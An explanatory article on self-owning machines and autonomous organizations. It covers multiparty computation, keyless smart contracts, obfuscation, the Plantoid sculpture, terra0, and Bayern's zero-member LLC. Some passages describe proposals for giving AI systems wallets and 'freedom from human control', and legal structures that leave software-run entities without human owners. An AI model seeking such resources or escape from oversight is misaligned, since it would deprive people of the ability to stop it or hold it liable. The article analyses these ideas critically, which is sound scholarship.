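For addition, each computer adds its own two shares. The results lie on a new line, y = 5x + 9, which hides the sum, 9. Multiplication is harder because the products lie on a curve, y = 6x² + 22x + 20, and two computers are no longer enough to recover the result. Further multiplications would make the curve more complicated. To prevent this, each computer treats its product as a new secret and splits it among all three on a fresh line. Each computer then multiplies the three pieces it receives by fixed weights, in this case 3, −3 and 1, and adds them. Since 3 × 48 − 3 × 88 + 140 = 20, each now holds a share of 20 on a straight line.

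Any program can be built from additions and multiplications of zeros and ones, but it runs slowly. The computers must not learn which branch of a secret "if" applies, so they calculate both and multiply the wrong one by zero. In 2013 Buterin estimated that the work grows with the cube of the number of participants. Ten computers need about 1,000 steps and a thousand need a billion. His laptop took about twenty seconds to run a billion steps. A year later he saw the network as the main bottleneck, since every multiplication requires a message. If a message takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 multiplications that depend on one another take 100 seconds. That is fast enough for a taxi to approve a repair bill but too slow for it to steer.

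Splitting a key also doesn't protect passwords. A program that rents a server usually has to send the hosting company a password, and Buterin noted that some computer must assemble the whole request before sending it, so that computer has the full password. Hosting companies could accept signed requests instead, since a group can sign a request without assembling the key, but few did.

The more serious weakness is that one party can pose as many servers. In Buterin's example, an attacker uses a network of infected computers to join the corporation as a few thousand servers, then empties its wallet once they hold more than half of the places. One remedy is to make each server prove that it controls, say, 100 bitcoins. To outnumber 1,000 honest servers, the attacker would then need more than 100,000 bitcoins. The network could also hold the coins as a bond and punish servers that cheat.

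Bonds work best against cheating that others can see. In Buterin's later design, the computers can detect a member that hands out false shares. But members who pool their shares in private can recover the key, and a payment they sign with it looks like any other. His design would also change the membership at intervals of an hour to a week, with the old members splitting their shares among the new ones. Years later, a majority of the members from one period could still pool their old shares and recover the secrets from that period. A private key doesn't expire, so a machine would be safer moving its money to a new address after each handover.

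Multiparty computation has since been deployed for tasks that require privacy, according to *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum that also describes it as potentially very efficient. The technique still typically depends on a committee whose members do not collude.

### Accounts without a key

On Ethereum, a program can hold money without a private key. *Smart Contracts*, a 2014 set of slides by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, distinguished accounts that outsiders own from contracts, which run code when they receive a message. A person spends from an account by signing with a key, while a contract's code determines when it spends.

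Suppose a contract holds the taxi's savings and may pay a registered garage up to $50 a day. When someone sends it a request, the computers that maintain the blockchain all run the contract's code. If the request meets the conditions, they lower the contract's balance and raise the garage's. The contract signs nothing, so a host has no key to steal. If one computer recorded a different result, its record would not match the others'.

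Everyone can read the contract's code and data, so passengers and backers can check that no clause lets the programmer withdraw the savings. But this also means the contract cannot store anything secret. If it held the password to a hosting account or the key to a Bitcoin address, anyone with a copy of the blockchain could use it.

A contract also cannot start by itself. Someone with an ordinary account must send a transaction and pay for the computation. The contract can offer a reward for this, and if the reward exceeds the fee, someone will probably do it. The taxi itself would still need a key to sign its reports to the contract, such as a report that it needs new tires. Someone who stole that key could send false reports, but the daily limit would keep the thief from misdirecting more than $50 a day. Keeping the savings in a contract and a little spending money in a chip is probably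 more practical than relying on the chip alone.

### Hiding the key in the code

Obfuscation would let even a public contract keep secrets. The 2001 theorem had ruled out perfect obfuscation, so cryptographers pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2013 Amit Sahai, Craig Gentry and several colleagues worked out how to build such an obfuscator. In *Cryptographic Code Obfuscation* (Bitcoin Magazine, 2014), Buterin explained what this could mean for autonomous organizations.

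His example was a password and its hash, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Program A prints the hash. Program B contains the password and computes the hash from it. Both give the same output, so their scrambled versions are indistinguishable. If someone could extract the password from the scrambled B, the same method would have to work on the scrambled A, which never contained the password, and that would mean reversing the hash.

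This argument relies on A, a program that does the same job without the secret. A wallet has no such counterpart, because signing its payments without the key would mean forging its signatures. The password example therefore does not prove that an obfuscated wallet is safe, and proving that takes a separate argument about the signature scheme.

Buterin saw many uses for the technique if it worked. An Ethereum contract could contain a Bitcoin key and sign payments when its conditions were met. It could log in to a bank's website and authorize transfers, while a helper relayed the encrypted messages without being able to read them. A person would presumably still have had to open the bank account. The contract could also rent servers, which would solve the problem of passwords.

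Even with obfuscation, people must trust whoever puts the key into the program not to keep a copy. A group could generate the key by multiparty computation, but then people must trust its members not to collude. Omohundro also asked how people would agree on an obfuscated contract. Passengers could no longer read the taxi's code to check for a clause in the programmer's favor.

Obfuscation was also far from practical. Two weeks after Buterin's article, Cryptography Engineering's *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014) cautioned that the new results were unlikely to make software unhackable soon. A breakthrough in 2020 gave obfuscation a firmer theoretical basis. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) welcomed the use of assumptions "that make real-world sense" but added caveats to the excited press coverage.

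In June 2026, Buterin (2026) called the running time of the most rigorous schemes "literally galactic" in *Obfuscation*. It grows faster than the tenth power of the security parameter, a measure of how hard a scheme is to break. At the usual value of 100, that means more than 10²⁰ steps, or over 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Unchained reported that his full estimate exceeded the lifetime of the universe. He hoped that researchers, with help from AI, could eventually cut the running time to a day on a powerful graphics processor.

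Two faster approaches offer weaker guarantees. Diamond iO relies on less tested mathematical assumptions, and Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, still judged it infeasible, though perhaps only a few improvements away from some uses. Local mixing adds junk operations to a program and repeatedly replaces small pieces with equivalent ones. No proof ties its security to a well-studied mathematical problem, and Buterin (2026) called it "a wild and risky bet" in *Obfuscation (Part III)*.

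Witness encryption, a more limited tool, has come closer to practical use. It locks a secret to a statement, and anyone who can prove the statement can unlock the secret. *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous* (Torpey, 2026) described Praxis, a scheme that David Tse and two colleagues published in November. Its encrypted file is 7.88 gibibytes, compared with hundreds of terabytes in a design from February. A Bitcoin key could be locked to the statement that a contract on another blockchain had approved a withdrawal. But whoever proves the statement gets the key itself, so the scheme suits a single payout better than a taxi's daily spending. The main version also needs a trusted setup, and whoever ran it could keep the means to decrypt everything.

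### Who could still stop it

Even if no human could spend the machine's money, people could stop the machine. A host can switch off the server. If the host also destroys the chip that sealed the only copy of the key, neither the program nor anyone else can spend the coins. Copies on other servers would help, but each server would charge rent. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, when an agent's balance runs out, the hosting company deletes the account and the agent with it. An Ethereum contract with no money stays on the blockchain, but it does nothing until someone pays to run it.

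The legal scholar Primavera De Filippi distinguished decisional from operational autonomy in a talk summarized in Joho the Blog's *Primavera De Filippi*. A driverless car has decisional autonomy if it chooses its own route, but it lacks operational autonomy as long as people maintain it. She argued that a smart contract has operational autonomy because no operator can stop it once it is on a blockchain. That is true of any single operator, but the fork after the theft from The DAO showed that enough operators acting together can override a contract.

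During 2014, Buterin changed his view on whether anyone should be able to stop such programs. In February he wrote in Bitcoin Magazine that DAOs would be "impossible to shut down", but that everyone could monitor their balances and payments, and the authorities could still pursue their members. By December he was describing networks that would hide those balances and payments. If these networks led to much more crime, he expected governments, and perhaps volunteer hackers, to try to take them down, and thought that "perhaps they would even be justified" in doing so.

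He also pointed out that these networks had an "inevitable backdoor", because a majority of the computers holding the shares could collude to reveal the data or stop the program. If society overwhelmingly opposed what a network was doing, its operators would have plenty of opportunity to intervene. But the operators need not represent society, and they could also use the backdoor to steal from a harmless taxi, or choose not to use it against a criminal service that paid them well.

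### Artificial intelligence with a wallet

Omohundro suggests in his slides that smart contracts could constrain robots and AIs through "self-enforcing structures" and a legal framework, but he does not explain how. A contract could withhold money from a robot that broke its terms, but this would matter only if the robot needed the money. He also suggests that AI could help contracts perceive the world, act in it and settle disputes.

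By contrast, Trent McConaghy, who had worked on AI for nearly twenty years before turning to blockchains, argued in *AI DAOs* (2016) that a DAO would give an AI resources, ways to gain more, and possibly freedom from human control. "The first AI billionaire is coming", he wrote. He suggested that AI could make the decisions at the center of a smart contract or work at its edges, or that complex behavior could emerge from many simple agents.

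He thought the easiest place to start was The DAO itself. A token holder could give another contract the right to vote, and that contract might at first approve every proposal, then vote at random, then weigh several inputs, and eventually use a neural network. His more ambitious example was ArtDAO, which would generate pictures, sell them in limited editions, keep the ether it earned and make more pictures. In one version, investors would supply the first funds and a prediction market would choose the image-making program that traders expected to earn the most. ArtDAO would "die" if it ran out of ether, unless someone revived it.

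Generating the pictures on Ethereum could be expensive, so McConaghy suggested renting computers from Amazon or from a decentralized network. If ArtDAO used Amazon, a keyless contract could keep its savings safe, but Amazon could still switch off the program that made the art.

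## Plantoid and the law of a thing without an owner

Plantoid is a metal flower that collects bitcoin and is meant to use it to hire artists to make more Plantoids. People could already give it money when McConaghy published ArtDAO, which was only a proposal. De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar, began developing Plantoid in 2014, before Ethereum launched, and made it with the art collective Okhaos. The makers' own description, STWST's *plantoid*, also credits David Bovill, Vincent Roudaut and the metalworker Sara Renaud.

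Okhaos first showed Plantoid in September 2015 at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce* (2015), published on 1 November, dates the festival to October, but it ran from 3 to 7 September that year. The venue may have been STWST, an arts center in Linz, which lists the piece as a workshop in a 48-hour weekend program. By November the flower was in Paris while its makers looked for a more public place for it. It had received 0.01050490 bitcoin in online tips, worth $3.38.

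### From tips to offspring

*Plantoid* (De Filippi, 2017) divides the flower's reproduction into three phases. In the first, visitors send bitcoin to the sculpture's wallet. The flower responds with movement, light and music, and its petals open further as the balance grows. The phase ends when the balance reaches a threshold, which depends on the sculpture's size and form. The project's website suggested $1,000 for the first sculpture, so the $3.38 was about a third of one percent of the threshold.

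In the second phase, artists, welders and programmers propose designs for the next Plantoid, within rules stored on Ethereum. The rules may fix its materials, set aside a share of its income for charity, or determine who decides where it will stand. Software can't judge the merit of a design, so the donors vote. Each proposal has its own Bitcoin address, and a donor votes by sending a tiny payment there. Votes count in proportion to what each donor gave. In the third phase, the winner receives the money, builds the new sculpture and writes its rules.

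De Filippi expected a kind of natural selection, in which the Plantoids that people liked best would raise money fastest and have the most descendants. She also wanted to reverse the incentive in copyright. Artists usually earn money by restricting copies, but an artist who builds a Plantoid earns royalties from every copy.

In the version shown in 2015, a Plantoid passed 5 percent of the money it collected back to its ancestors and the artists who had made them, according to *Do Plantoids Dream of Electric Arts Council Grants?* (2015). Suppose that Plantoid A has produced Plantoid B, and B has collected $1,000. B sends back $50, which gives A and its artist $25 each if we assume they share it equally. The remaining $950 pays the artist who builds Plantoid C. A then needs only $975 in new tips to produce another Plantoid.

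At $25 each, A would need 38 successful children to earn its artist another $950. CoinDesk also mentions royalties from grandchildren, which would help, but the line of descendants would have to be long. De Filippi's chapter uses 1 percent as its example, which would make the royalty even smaller. She called the arrangement "a legitimate pyramid scheme". It is fairly harmless while donors expect nothing back, but her chapter also allows for Plantoids that pay their donors dividends from later Plantoids' income, and those dividends would depend on a steady supply of new donors.

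One Plantoid variant gave half of the tips it collected to COALA, a blockchain policy group that De Filippi had co-founded, and its descendants would inherit the rule. It would need $2,000 in tips to have $1,000 left to produce a child. COALA would not own the sculpture, but it would have a permanent claim on half its income, which is much of what an owner usually wants.

### Who could spend the tips

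Rob Myers, an artist and programmer who reviewed the work for the London arts organization Furtherfield, noted that Ethereum contracts could not yet manage bitcoin balances. He thought the makers could collect ether instead, or use one of the proposed systems for linking the two currencies.

Plantoid's rules were on one blockchain and its money was on another, and this gap matters more for control than Myers suggested. Ethereum's keyless contracts could not control bitcoin, so paying an artist required a private key. Neither the makers' text nor De Filippi's chapter says who held the key. If a member of Okhaos held it, that person could have spent the tips. If the computer inside the sculpture held it, whoever looked after the sculpture could have copied it. The first Plantoid was therefore probably not self-owning in the sense of control, although the wallet held just $3.38, which gave people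 little reason to test this.

It is also unclear who carried out the commissions. Furtherfield's gallery exhibited "mother and daughter Plantoids" in May and June 2017, according to a caption in De Filippi's chapter, but the caption does not identify who chose the daughter's design or paid for it. In 2026 De Filippi told Meier, in *When the Artwork Hires the Artist*, that she still often built new Plantoids herself. None of these accounts documents a complete round in which outsiders submitted designs, donors voted and the software paid the winner.

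Plantoid is not self-sufficient either, and De Filippi called autonomy "an aspiration". She told Meier that she designed Plantoid so that it could never die, since it needs money only to reproduce. Its contract can stay on Ethereum indefinitely, but the services that connect the sculpture to the blockchain keep shutting down or going out of date, and she has to replace them.

### What the donors decide

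By Buterin's test, Plantoid is a DO, though a heavily automated one. Software collects the money, detects when it reaches the threshold and counts the votes, but the donors are meant to choose the artist together, and that decision takes judgment. De Filippi's chapter nonetheless describes Plantoid as a DAO that only software administers. CoinDesk reported that a later Plantoid might choose its own artists, which would move it closer to a DAO.

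Weighting votes by money also allows abuse. Someone who gives $501 of the $1,000 has a majority, so they can submit a design, vote for it and collect $950, a gain of $449 before any building costs. The contract can't check whether the sculpture exists. De Filippi raised the legal problem with Meier: if an artist takes the money and builds nothing, it isn't clear who has a contract with whom, or who could sue.

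### Plantoids in galleries

Today anyone who donates cryptocurrency to a Plantoid receives a "seed" in the form of an NFT, a unique token on the blockchain. Seed holders vote on the next design, and when they resell a seed, part of the price goes back to the Plantoid. This arrangement deals with the mismatch between the two blockchains, provided that the Ethereum contract itself holds the money and no clause lets anyone withdraw it. It also lets people buy votes secondhand. De Filippi complained to Meier about the same problem in other blockchain projects, where whoever buys enough tokens gains power.

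The sculptures are numbered up to at least 16. A photograph in De Filippi and Bauman (2026, in *Living Aesthetics*) shows numbers 10, 11 and 12 in the Nevada desert in 2018. Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid16* describes a 2023 sculpture that generates animated poetry when someone feeds it. The numbers don't indicate how many Plantoids still exist or how many came from a donors' vote.

In an early text, the makers wrote that people do not buy or sell Plantoids. However, Kate Vass Galerie, which showed Plantoid #5 in Zürich in 2019, now marks it "sold out". Gazelli, a London gallery, exhibited another from October to December 2025, and its shop lists that sculpture as a product. It is unclear from the listings whether a buyer would get title to the metal or only the right to look after it.

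### A forest that buys itself

In May 2016, three people at the Berlin University of the Arts proposed *terra0*, a self-owning forest that would sell licenses to cut its own trees (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016). The founders would buy the land and sign it over to a smart contract in return for tokens representing a debt. Every six months, a program would use satellite pictures to calculate how much wood the contract could sell without shrinking the forest. The contract would use the proceeds to buy back the tokens. Once it had bought them all, the forest would have no debt and could save up for more land. In the simplest version, the founders would still adjust the program by hand when the forest expanded. Transferring the land to the contract is a larger obstacle, because a land registry needs the name of an owner it can recognize.

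### Can a thing have no owner?

Plantoid's makers conceded that it had no legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. They also insisted nobody could own it. Okhaos told CoinDesk that a gallery might exhibit a Plantoid, "but it is not possible to own one".

The concession undermines the claim, because a thing without legal personality can't own anything, including itself. Either someone else owns it or nobody does. Under ordinary property law, people who make an object from their own materials own the result. They can give up ownership by abandoning the object, but the next person who takes it intending to keep it generally becomes the owner. According to CoinDesk, the first Plantoid was made of materials from an abandoned train yard. If the railway had given up the scrap, Okhaos became its owner by collecting it. Someone could become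 the owner of an abandoned Plantoid in the same way.

The law can exclude some things from ownership, as it does with human beings. *Do Plantoids Dream of Electric Arts Council Grants?* uses this comparison to equate owning a Plantoid with slavery. But slavery is wrong because of what it does to the people enslaved, and there is no sign that a metal flower with a small computer inside is worse off for having an owner.

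The makers could still promise not to sell their work, and could lend it only to galleries that agreed to return it. The agreement would bind the galleries but not a thief, so the makers would probably have to claim title to recover a stolen sculpture. The tips raise a similar difficulty, because a gift needs a recipient that the law recognizes. A court would probably treat the money as a gift to the makers, perhaps with conditions attached.

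The terra0 paper cites Ecuador, whose constitution has given nature legal rights since 2008. But Ecuador's citizens adopted that constitution, and a smart contract can't grant itself the same standing. Bitcoin Magazine called it plausible that legal systems would eventually recognize DAOs, which would let Plantoids own themselves. Wyoming partly recognized DAOs in 2021, when it allowed them to register as companies and let software manage them, but members still own those companies.

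### A company without members

The more promising route is to use an existing kind of legal person. In 2011 Maxwell suggested that StorJ, his file-hosting program, could form a corporation to own its assets by ordering the paperwork through web forms. Each new copy would get a subsidiary, which the parent's corporation would own at first and the copy's users would own later. The subsidiary's charter would give those users very little authority. Maxwell wanted the program's autonomy to be "both a technical and legal reality". His plan would give StorJ's property an owner that can sue a dishonest host. But the corporation would need directors, and Delaware law, which governs many American corporations, requires them to be human.

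Shawn Bayern, a law professor who had also studied computer science, looked for a legal form that needed no people. His paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) cited the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 had imagined a corporation that became ownerless by buying back all its own shares.

Bayern's version used the limited liability company, or LLC, an American business form that can own property and make contracts in its own name. Its owners are called members, and an operating agreement sets out how it is run. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the procedure in four steps:

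1. A founder registers an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the machine, and any rights in its software, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

If this works for Hearn's taxi, the taxi does not quite own itself, because it belongs to a company that has no owner. Outsiders must be able to verify the software's decisions, so that a court can tell what the agreement requires, but the software doesn't have to be intelligent. The company could keep a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to respond to lawsuits, because without one it might lose any case by failing to appear.

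An LLC could also solve Plantoid's problem with artists who take the money and build nothing. The company would be a party to the commission and could sue the artist, provided that its software could detect the breach and contact a lawyer.

### Objections to Bayern

The difficulty is the fourth step. The model LLC act that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, and lawyers can disagree about whether an operating agreement may override that rule. Matthew Scherer argued that courts would not let a company continue after its last member had left. By Bayern's account, his main point was that even if the wording of some statutes allowed this, it would violate their intent and structure, and courts would treat it as an abuse.

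Bayern replied that company law had accepted stranger arrangements, and that single-owner companies, now routine, also began as what many considered a loophole. He added that only one state's courts would have to accept his reading, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

He also offered two ways to avoid the fourth step's difficulty. In one, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company is then the other's only member, so no human owns either. Corporate law often stops shares held in such a loop from voting, but LLC statutes generally don't have an equivalent rule. The companies wouldn't need to vote anyway, since their agreements already require them to follow the software.

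In the other, human members remain, but the agreement makes it practically impossible for them to change anything, for example by requiring more votes than they can ever gather. Bayern pointed out that deadlocked companies are common and that courts already tolerate them. This arrangement is probably the easiest to defend in court, but it is also the furthest from a machine without an owner, because the company still has human owners.

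Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. These laws may not stop Bayern's technique, in which the company is the legal person and follows the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed his method more directly, proposing to bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies. Bayern acknowledged that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relied on.

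### Who pays for the damage

In March 2015, Wright and De Filippi warned in *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia* that governments and large companies could lose the ability to control people's activities "through existing means". They called for new ways to regulate how people create and deploy decentralized organizations.

Existing legal means might fail when an ownerless machine causes harm. Suppose an ownerless taxi injures a cyclist. She could try suing the manufacturer, the programmers or the backers who paid for the first car, but each would say the taxi was no longer theirs. If an LLC owned the taxi, she would have a clear defendant. But limited liability would protect the company's founder, so she could recover only the company's assets and any insurance. In the invented accounts for Hearn's taxi, those assets were a used car and at most $7,200.

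Collecting even that much could be difficult. If a company refuses to pay a court judgment, the court can usually order its bank to hand over the money. A court can't take money from a wallet whose key no human holds, unless the software follows court orders. It could still have the car towed away. The better a machine's makers keep its money out of human control, the more its victims depend on property that someone can physically seize.

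### An economic Skynet

Lynn LoPucki objected to Bayern's technique because it might work. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies controlled by algorithms would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have an advantage over companies controlled by people. A prosecutor can't threaten an algorithm with prison. Bayern quotes LoPucki as writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's argument. Bayern's 2019 essay calls this reaction "honest horror." It answers doubts about whether the technique is legal but leaves the benefits and dangers of such entities for another occasion.

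In his review of Plantoid, Myers had warned of a less violent danger, an "economic Skynet", named after the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. People might end up as "peons in an algorithmic gig economy", working for systems whose built-in incentives had little to do with what anyone needed. He saw the same danger in corporations, charitable trusts and high-frequency trading programs, which can all keep serving a purpose that someone set long ago.

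He thought art was a mild case because Plantoid exists to pay people to make art, and artists outside the top of the market badly need new sources of money. He expected that art DAOs were more likely to support these artists than to overrun the world with sculptures. That seems right for Plantoid, which depends on voluntary tips and has struggled to reproduce. But his reassurance depends on what the software pays people to do, and someone could use nearly the same contract to commission burglaries.
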